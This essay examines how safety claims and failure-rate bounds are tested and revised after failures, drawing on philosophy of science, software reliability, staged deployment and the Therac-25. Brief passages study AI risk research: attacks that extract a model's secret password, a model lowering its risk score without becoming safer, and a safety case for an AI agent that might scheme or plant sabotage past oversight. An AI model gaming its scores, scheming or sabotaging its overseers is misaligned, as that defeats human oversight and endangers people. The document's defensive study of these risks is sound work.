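Record C shows the difference. Suppose the developers gave each of their two premises (no outside connection, and no other way out) a 1% chance of being false. After the leak, each has about a 50% chance of being false. But if a hidden connection was nine times as likely as any other route to have let a document out by now, there is about a 90% chance that the connection was the cause. If the document turns up on a contractor's backup disk, the investigators can mostly stop looking for a hidden connection.

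Sober dislikes the Bayesian approach because its starting probabilities often have no objective basis. For example, he asks how probable Newton's theory is if there are seven planets. If the answer rests on one person's opinions, other people have no reason to blame the same premise.

He prefers to compare likelihoods, and illustrates this with two imaginary tests for tuberculosis. One gives a positive result for 997 of every 1,000 people with the disease and 2 of every 1,000 without it. For the other, the figures are 990 and 5. A man called Newman tests positive, and nobody knows which test he took. The result strongly favours tuberculosis, by about 500 to 1 if he took the first test and 200 to 1 if he took the second. Which test it favours depends on whether Newman is ill, so someone who has no idea whether he is ill can't use the result to judge which test he took. The same evidence therefore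 bears very differently on the hypothesis that he has tuberculosis and on the auxiliary assumption about which test he took, so both versions of the Duhem-Quine view are false.

His method can be applied to record B. Suppose the failure rate in use is either 1 in 1,000 or 2.5 in 1,000. Suppose also that the test was either just like use or so much easier that the system would fail only once in 10,000 test runs. The chance of 3,000 clean test runs followed by exactly 25 failures in 10,000 runs is then as follows, in millionths:

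| Failure rate in use | Test like use | Test easier than use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 21 |
| 2.5 in 1,000 | 44 | 59,000 |

Record B is more probable under the higher rate in both columns, by factors of 30 and 2,700, and more probable under the easier test in both rows, by factors of 15 and about 1,350. It is therefore evidence against both the bound and the premise that the test resembled use.

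This works only for alternatives somebody has thought of. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, John Couch Adams and Jean Joseph Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and proposed an eighth planet, which turned out to be Neptune. When Mercury strayed, Le Verrier and others proposed another planet, Vulcan, but the fault was in Newton's theory. Sober thinks philosophy can only help scientists compare the replacements, and shouldn't tell them which premise to replace.

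Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that scientists regularly solve such problems by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. This seems to be the best advice here, because the office can check most of its premises directly.

### What a sampled bound assumes

| Premise | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|
| Test runs resembled runs in use | The two sets of documents differ in type or source, and most failures are in types that were rare in the test |
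| Runs were independent | Failures come in clusters, or stop when someone restarts the system |
| The system has not changed | Documents that passed the test now fail |
| Someone noticed every failure | People who recheck a random sample of "successes" find mistakes |
| The sample was not unusually lucky | A new test of the same kind produces failures, and the other four premises hold up |

The premise about luck differs from the others because nobody is at fault if it fails, and the confidence level already allows for that possibility.

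The resemblance between test and use covers more than the documents. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that had no need to know its location, and whose developer assured the assessors that any dependence on GPS signals had been deliberately avoided. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A log of its successes would not have revealed the problem, since the signal had presumably been there throughout.

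Independence can also fail without anyone noticing. Part of Linux's working memory keeps whatever was there before the computer started, and Linux uses this leftover data to generate random numbers. According to a story that Ladkin and Littlewood repeat, someone tidied this up by setting the memory to zero, and important functions stopped working. A program with leftover data in memory does not start every run in the same state, so its runs may not be independent. But a program may need some memory to do its job, as when a controller that watches for a rapid rise in temperature has to remember earlier readings. Ladkin and Littlewood solve this by counting everything between two resets as a single run, which can make the runs independent again.

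They also require perfect detection of failures, including failures that other failures hide. If the office's system alters a document and then crashes, the log may show only the crash. Poor detection in the test could explain record B without any change in the system or the work. If the system failed in 2.5 of every 1,000 test runs but the testers noticed only one failure in five, they had a 22% chance of seeing none.

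### Bad luck or changed conditions

The figures in a table like Sober's depend on the rates someone puts into it. A reviewer can also compare test and use without choosing any rates.

If the failure rate was also 2.5 in 1,000 during testing, the chance of a clean test was about 1 in 1,800. If the rate was 1 in 1,000 throughout, the clean test was just lucky, but the chance of 25 or more failures in use was 1 in 20,000. A rate in between doesn't explain both records well either. The best fit to the two together is 25 in 13,000, or 1.9 in 1,000, and at that rate the chance of a clean test was still only about 1 in 320.

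To get a single figure, the reviewer takes the 25 failures as given and asks where they fell. If test and use were alike, each failure was equally likely to fall on any of the 13,000 runs, of which 10,000 were in use. The chance that all 25 fell in use is about

(10,000/13,000)^25 = 0.14%

This makes it hard to believe that the office's failure rate stayed constant, whatever that rate was. For record A, the same calculation gives 50/3,050, or 1.6%. This result is a reason to check the premises, but one failure is not enough to establish that anything changed.

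As before, the calculation assumes that failures are independent. If each fault in use instead spoils a batch of five documents, record B contains five events in 2,000 batches. The developers drew their test documents at random, so nearly all came from different batches, and the test covered about 3,000 batches. The chance that all five events fell in use is then (2,000/5,000)^5, or about 1%, which is much less striking than 0.14%.

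A low figure shows that something differed between test and use, but not what. To find out, the developers can first run the 25 failed documents through the version they tested, several times each if the system has some randomness in it. If that version handles them correctly, the system or its set-up has changed. If it fails on them too, the developers need to find out why the test contained no such documents. They can also run the original 3,000 documents through the current version. Any new failures mean that the system has changed or that the testers missed something, and the saved results of the first test should show which.

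If the system hasn't changed, the mix of documents may have. Suppose the system fails on 1 in 50 handwritten documents and 1 in 10,000 others, and that handwritten documents made up 1% of the test but make up 12% of the documents processed in use. The failure rate was then 0.3 in 1,000 in the test and is 2.5 in 1,000 in use, although the program is identical. The test had about a 40% chance of showing no failures, so a clean result would not have required unusual luck.

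About 24 of the 25 failures in record B would then be in handwritten documents, a pattern that is easy to spot. But any 25 documents have something in common, so a reviewer who looks for a shared feature can find one that didn't cause the failures, like Mayo's Texan, who paints a target around his bullet holes. The explanation therefore needs to be tested on new documents. If it is right, 300 new handwritten documents should produce about six failures.

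To check whether the first clean result was luck, the developers can repeat the original test with new documents from the same source. If the failure rate there was 2.5 in 1,000 all along, they should see seven or eight failures. A second clean test would all but rule out luck, since two in a row would have a chance of about 1 in 3 million at that rate.

### Evidence against the bound and evidence against the test

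Suppose the reviewer discovers that the developers took all 3,000 test documents from one quiet week in August. This undermines the bound but is not evidence that the failure rate is high. The 25 failures in record B are evidence of a high rate, and would be even if the test had been perfect.

The distinction matters most for record A. The test and the 50 runs in use, one of which failed, together give an upper bound of 1.6 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If the test is worthless, the office has only the 50 runs as evidence, and the upper bound rises to 91 in 1,000. A flaw in the test would therefore weaken the safety case far more than the failure that led someone to look for it.

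For record B, the test matters less to the verdict, because the 10,000 runs in use are enough to reject the bound without it. The reviewer still has a reason to investigate, because other claims in the safety case may rely on the same test, or on documents that the developers chose in the same way. A flaw would undermine those claims too, even if nothing has gone wrong with them yet.

A reviewer's case against the bound can also be undermined. If a clerk logged twelve of the failures twice, record B contains only 13 distinct failures, too few to reject a limit of 1 in 1,000.

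### When the record surprises the assessor's prior

An assessor who uses Bayesian methods can also detect a false premise by calculating, before updating, how probable the record was under the prior, averaged over all the failure rates the prior allows. If the record was very improbable, statisticians call this a prior-data conflict.

The assessor who started with a uniform prior updated it on the 3,000 clean tests. This gave a 0.14% chance of 25 or more failures in the next 10,000 runs, and a 1.6% chance of at least one failure in the next 50. These figures match those from the comparison of test and use because the assessor knew nothing about the system apart from the test.

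Bayesian updating produces a posterior whether or not the prior and the record are compatible, so it doesn't by itself show when they conflict. For record B, pooling gives an expected failure rate of 2.0 in 1,000, while the runs in use alone give 2.6. If conditions changed between the earlier evidence and the runs in use, 2.0 is not the rate under either set of conditions, yet pooling makes it look more precise than 2.6, the better estimate.

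The most optimistic of the three assessors has a similar problem with record A. Under that assessor's prior, a failure within 50 runs had a probability of only about 1 in 200. The assessor is now almost certain that the rate is 1 in 500, but only because the prior's one alternative was 1 in a million. A rate of 1 in 50, which the prior excluded, fits the record four times as well. The low prior probability of a failure within 50 runs was a hint that the prior had left something out.

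A conflict doesn't show what is wrong. The prior may have been too optimistic, the test may have been unrepresentative, or the office may have been unlucky. The absence of a conflict isn't reassuring either if the prior was vague, because someone who has no test results and considers every failure rate equally likely will find almost no record surprising.

### Whether software has a failure rate at all

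All of this assumes that there is a failure rate to estimate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that this assumption is unwarranted for most software. The usual statistical model gives every run the same chance of success, but software retains state from earlier runs and its environment keeps changing, so that chance can vary from run to run.

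One of their examples is a program with a 16-bit counter that increases by one on every run. After 65,535 correct runs, the next run returns the counter to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. Anyone who had watched the correct runs would have been very confident in the program, even though it was certain to fail on the next one.

This example is less damaging than it seems, because the bound is true in the long run. A clean record of that length supports a bound of about one failure in 22,000 runs, and the program fails once in 65,536. The observers started with the counter at zero, the only starting value from which they would have missed the failure.

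Another of their programs can't handle 29 February. Someone who starts it on 1 March 2016 can record 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, but the program fails the next day. Statistics are much less help here, because a thousand copies running over the same four years would produce a thousand times as many hours without including a leap day. Daniels and Tudor make the same general point that running a million copies for an hour each doesn't show whether a single copy will last for two hours.

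Ladkin and Littlewood would accept much of this. They set strict conditions for using the model and are scathing about suppliers who just "put in the numbers". If a supplier claims that an operating system has run for 100 million hours without a failure, they reply that the exact sequence of inputs between switching it on and switching it off has probably never occurred twice, and that they can't see how anyone would show that future use will match the past. They disagree with Daniels and Tudor about how much software meets the conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood think that many nuclear protection systems do, because they return to the same initial state after every demand. Daniels and Tudor allow that the model might suit a simple interlock with no memory, but not much else. Industry standards also disagree about the statistical techniques. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety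 systems, accepts them, while DO-178C, which covers aircraft software, does not.

Daniels and Tudor overstate their case in places. They claim that the mathematics requires a failure-free record and that one failure means starting again, but Littlewood and Wright's calculations can include failures. Their evidence for the aviation approach is partly statistical. They say that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service has been destroyed because software developed to the aviation standard failed to implement its requirements. Expecting the same in future means inferring from an operating record, which requires the usual premises about unchanged conditions.

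They would rather rely on formal methods, which prove that a program meets its requirements. (Tudor's company, D-RisQ, makes a tool for this.) Such a proof would have caught the leap-year fault if the requirements covered leap years. But they also say that requirements are the weak link in aircraft software, and a proof can't show that the requirements are safe. Their examples are a valuable list of ways a bound's premises can fail, but they don't show that a program has no failure rate when those premises hold.

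### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5, flight 501 in 1996, carried software from Ariane 4. The new rocket's different flight path produced a value too large for the old code, and the flight ended in under a minute. Daniels and Tudor cite the accident as proof that even a small change in the operational profile can be catastrophic.

In September 2020, members of a system safety mailing list argued about what else the flight proved. Thierry Coq wrote that it had "disproved any probabilistic approach on software" that did not start from a failure frequency of 1. Ladkin answered that he had no idea what this meant. He thought everyone would agree that the circumstances behind the failure were certain to arise during the launch, and he didn't see what probability had to do with it.

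Peter Bishop (2020) disagreed with the claim. He said that statistical testing has to use a realistic profile, and that if engineers had simulated an Ariane 5 launch, the software would have crashed the first time. They would have concluded that it was very unlikely to meet a target such as one crash in 100 launches. If they had then fixed the fault and completed 300 simulated launches without a failure, they could have claimed that target with 95% confidence. Bishop asked how confident anyone would be about the next launch if the fault had been repaired without those tests.

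Bishop is right that the accident doesn't refute the method. The software's flights on Ariane 4 supported a failure-rate bound for Ariane 4, and that bound may well have been true. The false premise was that Ariane 5 would give the software the same kind of inputs. But Bishop's answer depends on the engineers knowing which launch profile to simulate, and they couldn't have discovered that a profile was wrong by testing with it. The 300 simulated launches would also have to vary as real ones do, because a program that gives the same output for the same input will pass every copy of a launch it has already passed.

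### Extrapolating rare failures of AI models

The developers of an AI model often can't run enough tests to see even one of the failures that worry them. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues proposed using near misses to forecast such failures. They give each test prompt a score for how likely the model is to misbehave in response. They take the ten highest scores, plot them against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and draw a straight line through the points. They then extend the line to forecast the worst score among the far larger number of prompts the model receives in use.

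The forecast still assumes that the test contained the right kinds of prompt. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) find that the forecast tends to be too high in typical cases, which errs on the side of caution. It can be too low if the test misses a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that turns up in use. In their constructed example, a language model has a secret password and users try to extract it. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none, but the 891 prompts that stand for real use almost always contain at least one.

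The same thing happened with real user prompts instead of constructed ones. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts labeled "toxic" and forecast the worst case for eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecast was too low for all eleven.

They also made the test differ from use by drawing the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks, and the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They prove that two sets of prompts can be almost the same by standard statistical measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart, if the number of runs is large enough. Ladkin and Littlewood's demand for identical inputs therefore matters here as well.

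More encouragingly, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that estimates from a random 30% of 7,725 harmful queries reliably predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70%. But a random split makes the queries sampled and the queries predicted alike by design. The queries were also 25 paraphrases each of only 309 originals, so the chance that the 30% missed any particular original entirely was about 1 in 7,000. The study therefore hardly tested whether the estimates fail when the sample misses a kind of query.

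*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives two reasons why failures that look negligible in training can matter later. First, failures may become more common because people attack the model or because it meets situations in which it pursues the wrong goal. This makes a premise of the bound false. Second, the model may be used so many times that even a rare failure is almost certain to happen eventually. This doesn't affect the premises.

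Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its failures are easier to forecast. In the password example, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. An early version, however, made the model more predictable partly by making it worse. The error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum now block changes that would directly raise a risk score.

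A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, because the score covers only the first word or word fragment of the reply. Researchers checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original gave away the password in 388 of its 8,064 replies, and the trained version in none. The researchers have tried the method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

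## Choosing whether to continue, restrict, repair or stop

While investigators look for the cause of a failure, documents keep arriving, and somebody has to decide whether the system should continue processing them. That decision depends on how much harm would result if the developers' claim were false, as well as on how likely the claim is to be true, so stopping the system may be sensible even when the claim is probably true.

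Suppose each document the system processes is worth 1 unit to the office and each failure does 2,000 units of harm. The system is then worth using only if its expected failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. With the uniform prior, the expected rate after the 3,000 clean tests was 0.33 in 1,000, so the expected harm was 0.67 units per document, which is less than the benefit. Record A raises the expected rate to 0.66 in 1,000 and the expected harm to 1.31 units. The office now loses about 0.31 units per document on average and should stop using the system, even though the failure rate is still about 81% likely to be within the bound of 1 in 1,000.

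The bound was never a good guide to this decision. A failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 satisfies it, but the expected harm is then 2 per run, so the office could be certain that the bound held and still be worse off for using the system.

The three assessors who disagreed so widely about record A are a good illustration. After the failure, one was 91% confident in the bound, one 51% and one 1%. Their expected harms per run are 2.2, 2.1 and 4.0, so all three should advise the office to stop, and the most confident of them expects slightly more harm than the one in the middle. (The most confident assessor assumed from the start that a system within the bound would fail once in 1,000 runs, and should have advised against installing it.)

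Record A changes the decision only because the expected harm was already close to the benefit. If a failure did 500 units of harm, the expected harm would rise from 0.17 to 0.33 per run, and the office should keep using the system. If a failure did 5,000, the expected harm would have been 1.67 per run from the start, and the office should never have installed the system. With a benefit of 1 per run, Record A reverses the decision only if a failure does between about 1,500 and 3,000 units of harm.

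This calculation covers only the next document and leaves out what the office would learn by continuing. Suppose the office plans to process another 3,000 documents and to keep the system after that only if none of them fails. The expected loss over those documents is about 930 units, and there is about a 25% chance that none fails. In that case, the expected harm falls back to 0.66 per run. An office with more than about 14,000 documents still to process therefore does better on average with this plan than by stopping. But the people harmed by failures in the meantime may not be the people who gain from the experiment. The office could learn the same thing with far less harm if clerks checked every document before anyone used it.

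### Responses short of stopping

Checking every document is one of several options between carrying on and giving up. For self-driving vehicles, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, describe restrictions that run from a lower speed, through keeping the vehicles out of certain areas, to grounding the whole fleet. The office's options, from mildest to most severe, are as follows:

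| Response | Finding that calls for it | What the developers must rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Log and continue | The record fits the claim, and the expected harm is still below the benefit | The confidence level or the upper bound, and the record behind it |
| Narrow the conditions of use | The failures belong to a kind of run that the office can recognise and keep away from the system | The conditions of use, the operational profile and the failure count, with a new claim that the restriction works |
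| Repair and retest | The developers have found a cause they can remove | The description of the system, and every claim whose evidence came from the old version |
| Suspend | The expected harm exceeds the benefit, or something happened that the case had ruled out, and nobody can yet fix it | The status of the claim, now marked as unsupported, with conditions for restarting |
| Withdraw the case | Much of the case depends on a false premise that nobody can replace, or no bound the evidence supports would justify using the system | The top-level claim and the argument for it |

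Restricting a system's use can greatly reduce the expected harm. In the earlier example, where the system fails mostly on handwritten documents, the expected harm per run is 5 units if it processes every document and 0.2 if it processes only the 88% that aren't handwritten. The safety argument then depends on the restriction, so it needs evidence that the restriction holds. If clerks let through one handwritten document in ten, the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.37 in 1,000 and the expected harm rises to about 0.7, which is still below the benefit but by a much smaller margin.

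After a repair, developers need to check which evidence still applies. Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, warns that a seemingly minor change can have major effects because the goals, assumptions and evidence in a safety case depend heavily on one another. He also notes that safety standards lack guidelines on maintaining a case. If the office's developers replace the part that reads documents, they need new tests, but their argument about the missing network connection still holds unless the replacement adds one.

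Record C warrants suspension because the office has no reliable escape rate to multiply by the harm. The developers had argued that documents could not leave, so nobody had estimated how often they would. If investigators find a cable and remove it, the developers can restore the old argument, supported by a new inspection. If investigators find routes that nobody can close, the developers have to withdraw the claim and argue that escapes are rare enough to accept.

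### Deciding on thresholds before anything fails

If an office first discusses these responses after a failure, it will do so under pressure, and some people in the room will badly want a particular answer. Safety performance indicators let people decide much of the response beforehand. Each indicator combines a quantity that someone monitors in use with a threshold, and is linked to a particular claim in the safety case.

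According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires manufacturers to build these indicators into the safety case, collect the violations and use them to improve the product. Manufacturers must also record which product version each measurement came from, and reconsider the indicators whenever they update the software.

The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, which count events that have already happened, such as crashes, from leading indicators, which are meant to warn of such events. One leading indicator is how often a fail-safe switches on unexpectedly. The standard does not allow manufacturers to rely on lagging indicators alone, and it highly recommends that they compare the predictions of the leading ones with later events and recalibrate.

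The office's failure count is a lagging indicator. The share of handwritten documents, which was 1% in the test, might be a leading one. Suppose the developers had set an alarm to go off at five handwritten documents in the first hundred. If the share in use were also 1%, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.3%. If the share were really 12%, the alarm would go off 99.5% of the time, and the system would have a 78% chance of processing those hundred documents without a failure. The office would probably learn that its test was unrepresentative before anyone was harmed.

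Ratiu and colleagues hold that a crossed threshold means the associated claim is false. That is right for a claim such as "no document leaves the network", if the log is correct. But a failure-rate bound may still be true even when the record justifies rejecting it.

The office may also need to stop using the system well before it can reject the bound. When 10,000 runs are pooled with the clean tests, six failures are enough to raise the expected harm above the benefit, but rejecting the bound takes sixteen. Before installing the system, the office could have written a rule to suspend it if the first failure came within about 1,000 runs, the second within 3,000 or the third within 5,000. Record A would have triggered the rule at once. If record B's failures were evenly spaced, the rule would have stopped the system at run 400, after a net loss of about 1,600 units, compared with 40,000 over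 the full record.

Such a rule sometimes suspends a system worth having. A system that fails on average once in 3,000 runs does more good than harm in this office, but it has a 28% chance of failing within its first 1,000 runs.

### Working back from the top-level claim

In larger systems with many components, engineers have to decide how often each component may fail before the whole system becomes unsafe. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, calculate this from a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that could combine to cause an accident. They raise one component's failure rate, keeping the others fixed, until the probability of the accident reaches its limit. They record the highest acceptable rate in a "safety contract", which also lists the parts of the fault tree and the safety case that depend on that component.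 If the component fails more often than this in use, the engineers know which claims to revisit.

One example is a driverless vehicle that carries goods around a factory where people also work. Its control system could fail about 8.5 times as often as the designers assumed before the vehicle became too likely to miss an obstacle. Each of its two laser sensors could fail about 8,000 times as often, because the other one is a backup. A monitoring team with limited time should therefore watch the control system.

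Jaradat and Punnekkat treat a contract as broken as soon as the observed frequency reaches the recorded maximum. A single failure in less than about 33 million years of combined operation would therefore break the control system's contract. That is a sensible reason to review the system, particularly when the assumed rate is so low. But if the same rule were used to decide whether the office's bound had been met, it would reject most systems that just meet the claim.

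### Objections to the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues criticize their own approach, listing eleven ways in which an argument based on indicators could fail. Some concern coverage. In an open and changing environment, perhaps no set of indicators can catch every problem. A claim may be false while its indicator looks fine, and a large safety case has more claims than anyone can monitor. Others concern the response to a violation. The team may not find the cause soon enough, or may act too late or too weakly to prevent an accident.

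Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves, using eight "meta-SPIs". One detects accidents that happen when no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold, which shows that the set of indicators has a gap. Another detects a repeat violation that arrives before the team has finished analysing the last one, which shows that the team can't keep up and should take emergency measures. Others detect violations that nobody can explain and responses that fail to stop further violations. If a restriction doesn't work, they call for a tighter one immediately, up to grounding the fleet.

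This only partly addresses coverage. If monitoring reveals a missing indicator only after an accident, that is too late for the people in that accident, though it may help others later. Ratiu and colleagues call their set incomplete and leave testing it to future work.

The objection about time is easier to answer, because operators can restrict the system first and investigate afterwards. Suppose the office processes 1,000 documents a day and the system fails 2.5 times in 1,000. Running the system during a week's investigation would cause about 35,000 units of harm, while suspending it for that week would lose 7,000 units of benefit. The calculation is harder if stopping is dangerous, as it would be for a vehicle in the middle of a motorway.

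### Feeding operating data into the risk model

A crossed threshold shows which claim is in doubt, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, calculate this by feeding operating data back into the risk model behind the safety case. They use "dynamic assurance" to mean justified confidence, maintained throughout a system's use, that its risk is still at the approved level. They worry most about practical drift, in which operators loosen one safety margin after another to save time, encouraged because nothing bad has happened yet.

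Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position on the runway. One of the barriers against running off the side is a failover that disengages the network when it can no longer detect the runway markings. The failover failed in 8 of 32 tests, so they start with a 75% chance that it works. They set a threshold of two failures in ten taxi operations.

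After the aircraft goes into service, the operators delay the point at which the failover takes over, to make better use of the runway. The failover then fails in four of ten operations. Adding these ten operations to the test results gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. Denney and Pai also infer that something obscured the markings in the four failures, and raise the probability of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%. With both changes, the modelled probability of running off the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but the risk stays in the same broad category on the usual chart.

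Then the operators delay the emergency braking as well. The probability rises to 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the original figure, and breaches the target. No aircraft has left a runway, so an operator who counted only accidents would see nothing wrong.

Denney and Pai offer these numbers as an illustration, and some of them would mislead a real operator. A failover exactly as good as the tested one would cross the threshold 47% of the time. Pooling the failover's tests with its record in service also overstates its reliability, because the operators had changed how it worked in between, and it succeeded only 60% of the time in service. Even 60% may be too high, because Denney and Pai count the other six operations as successes for the failover but treat the markings as visible in those operations when they update the probability of obscured markings. If the markings were visible, the failover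 wasn't needed in those six operations, and it failed every time it was needed. Denney and Pai also assume that the original risk met the target, but elsewhere they suggest a target of one accident in 100,000 operations under these conditions, and the original risk of 1.6 in 100,000 would already exceed that.

None of this is a fault in the general approach. The office needed an expected harm per run to make its decision, and a risk model updated with new data can estimate that even when accidents are too rare for their rate to be estimated by counting them. The estimate will be no more reliable than the rules for counting runs and deciding which versions of the system to pool.

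### Fallback claims and staged deployment

Developers can prepare for a breach by arguing for more than one bound. Bishop and colleagues suggest a sequence of fallback claims, each weaker than the last, with a probability that it is true if the stronger claim before it turns out to be false. In their earlier example, 1% of doubt about a claimed rate of one in a billion, with a worst case of 1 in 1,000, raised the upper bound on the expected rate to 1 in 100,000. Suppose the developers can also argue, with 90% confidence, that if the main claim is false the rate is still at most one in a million. The upper bound becomes

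0.99 × 10^−9 + 0.01 × (0.9 × 10^−6 + 0.1 × 10^−3) ≈ 10^−6

or about one in a million, a tenth of what it was without the fallback.

A fallback is useful only if it still holds when the main claim fails. If the office's developers base a bound of 1 in 1,000 and a fallback of 1 in 200 on the same 3,000 tests, a flaw in the tests undermines both. They would do better to base the fallback on something else, such as a separate program that checks the system's output. They should also say beforehand what the fallback permits. If each run brings 1 unit of benefit and the failure rate is 1 in 200, the office should use the system only for documents where a failure would do less than 200 units of harm.

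Bishop and colleagues also recommend introducing new systems in small numbers at first, so that confidence can grow with experience. They note that some industries already do this, even though their formal claims, taken literally, would make such caution unnecessary. The office might stage its deployment by giving the system 1,000 documents before giving it the rest. If the failure rate is 2.5 in 1,000, the system has a 92% chance of failing on at least one of those documents, and the expected harm is 5,000 units instead of the 50,000 in record B.

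However, the first stage has to resemble the later ones. A trial in a department that receives only typed letters would reveal almost nothing about handwritten documents, even though such a department is an attractive place to start because little is likely to go wrong there.

### Revising a bound or rescuing it

After a breach, developers can nearly always revise the claim to fit the record. Often they should, because a bound that the evidence no longer supports has to change. But they may also revise it just to stop the failure from counting against it, and the two kinds of revision can look much the same in the written safety case.

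Developers who revise a claim after a breach should be able to justify the new claim, and their way of counting, to someone who has not seen which runs failed. They must apply that way of counting to the whole record, including successes, and state what future record would make them give up the new claim. They must also take the new claim into account when deciding how to use the system. If a bound triples and nobody reconsiders what the system is used for, the revision was probably made only for appearances.

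Raising the office's bound after record B can pass this test. The 10,000 runs in use give an upper bound of 3.5 failures in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The developers adopt that bound, keep all 25 failures in the count and set a threshold for the next 10,000 runs. The office stops using the system wherever a failure would do 2,000 units of harm, because at the new bound the expected harm could be as high as 7 units per run.

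Suppose the developers keep the bound of 1 in 1,000 and argue that 21 of the failures should not count because clerks noticed and corrected them. That leaves four failures in 10,000 runs, few enough to support the bound. Even if the clerks did correct them, the original claim was about the system alone, so the developers have kept the number but changed what it describes. To do this honestly, they would claim 1 in 1,000 for the system and clerks together, give evidence that the clerks reliably catch mistakes, and test the combination on new documents.

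Restricting the system to typed documents can also be either kind of revision. If the developers exclude the 24 failures on handwritten documents, they must also exclude the roughly 1,200 handwritten documents from the total, which leaves one failure in 8,800 runs. They chose this restriction because almost all the failures were on handwritten documents, so they should test the system on new typed documents before relying on that figure.

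*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns of "pathological coherence", in which a safety case is coherent only because its authors left out whatever didn't fit. When deciding how to respond to a breach, reviewers should ask these questions from the paper: does the case make sense only after someone has narrowed the boundary of the system, does it accommodate anomalies too easily, and what happened to the experts who disagreed?

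### Revision in AI safety cases

Safety cases for frontier models, the most capable AI models, are recent. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that research on these cases concentrates on whether a model is safe to deploy and neglects what happens after release. In older industries, people maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the AI work mentions monitoring and other later steps, but they find little detail.

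Habli and colleagues observe that these safety cases are usually about a model's capabilities, apart from any particular deployment. Without a particular use, there is no operational profile, and nobody can compare the benefit of a run with the harm of a failure. Developers then have little basis for choosing a threshold.

Barrett and colleagues start from a particular use. In August 2026 they published a draft safety case for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. The company wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. The top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty.

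The draft specifies in advance what triggers some restrictions, retests and suspensions. If RobotCorp changes the model, the software around it or its permissions, the agent may only propose code until it passes a new evaluation. If the company confirms that the agent has been scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own), it suspends the agent and removes everything the agent has contributed since the last verified version, pending new checks. It also audits shipped products and recalls them if necessary.

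Barrett and colleagues also revised part of the argument. They had inherited from a Google DeepMind safety case the assumption that a company's oversight works as well on AI agents as on human employees. They withdrew it because it was too vague for any measurement to count against it, and replaced it with the claim that oversight will catch at least a stated proportion of deliberately planted sabotage. They kept the old assumption in the document, marked as withdrawn, so that readers can see what changed. This easily passes the test for honest revision, since the new claim can be shown to be false. They have yet to set the proportion or gather the evidence.

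The figure of 1 in 10,000 has weaker support. Barrett and colleagues list "no derivation of the numeric target and no confidence assessment" among their open problems and rate it as moderately severe. They divide the figure among different sources of harm and allow 1 in 40,000 for scheming. The agent could scheme through the robots' code or by attacking the company's systems. The draft assigns the whole 1 in 40,000 to the code, leaving nothing for the attacks, though they say they have not yet settled this division. These gaps endanger nobody, because the draft is meant to try out a method and the imaginary company is only deciding whether to fund further work.

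In a real case, RobotCorp could never test the top-level claim by counting, because 95% confidence would take about 30,000 three-month periods without unacceptable harm, or 7,500 years. It would have to revise the claim through the smaller ones, as Jaradat and Punnekkat do with their fault tree, and that requires knowing how far the top-level figure can rise before the risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose tests showed that the company's oversight caught less sabotage than planned, and the safety team proposed raising the limit to 1 in 5,000. Without a derivation of the original figure, nobody could tell whether the new one was acceptable.

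## What happened to safety claims after real accidents

In March 1983, engineers at Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) analysed the safety of their new radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25. They put the probability that its computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the probability that it would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. They justified neither figure. RobotCorp's draft likewise has no derivation for its 1 in 10,000. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

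### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, and a turntable first had to move the right equipment into the beam's path. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam off if something was wrong. On the Therac-25, AECL left much of this job to software.

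The engineers left software errors out of their fault tree because, they said, extensive testing had reduced them. They counted a wrong choice by the computer only if faulty hardware or random electrical noise caused it. The overdoses therefore didn't refute the figure of 4 in a billion, which may have been right. If it was a probability per treatment, a million treatments would have had only a 0.4% chance of including one such error. But the engineers were wrong to use the figure to estimate how often the machine would harm someone, because that also required assuming that software errors were negligible.

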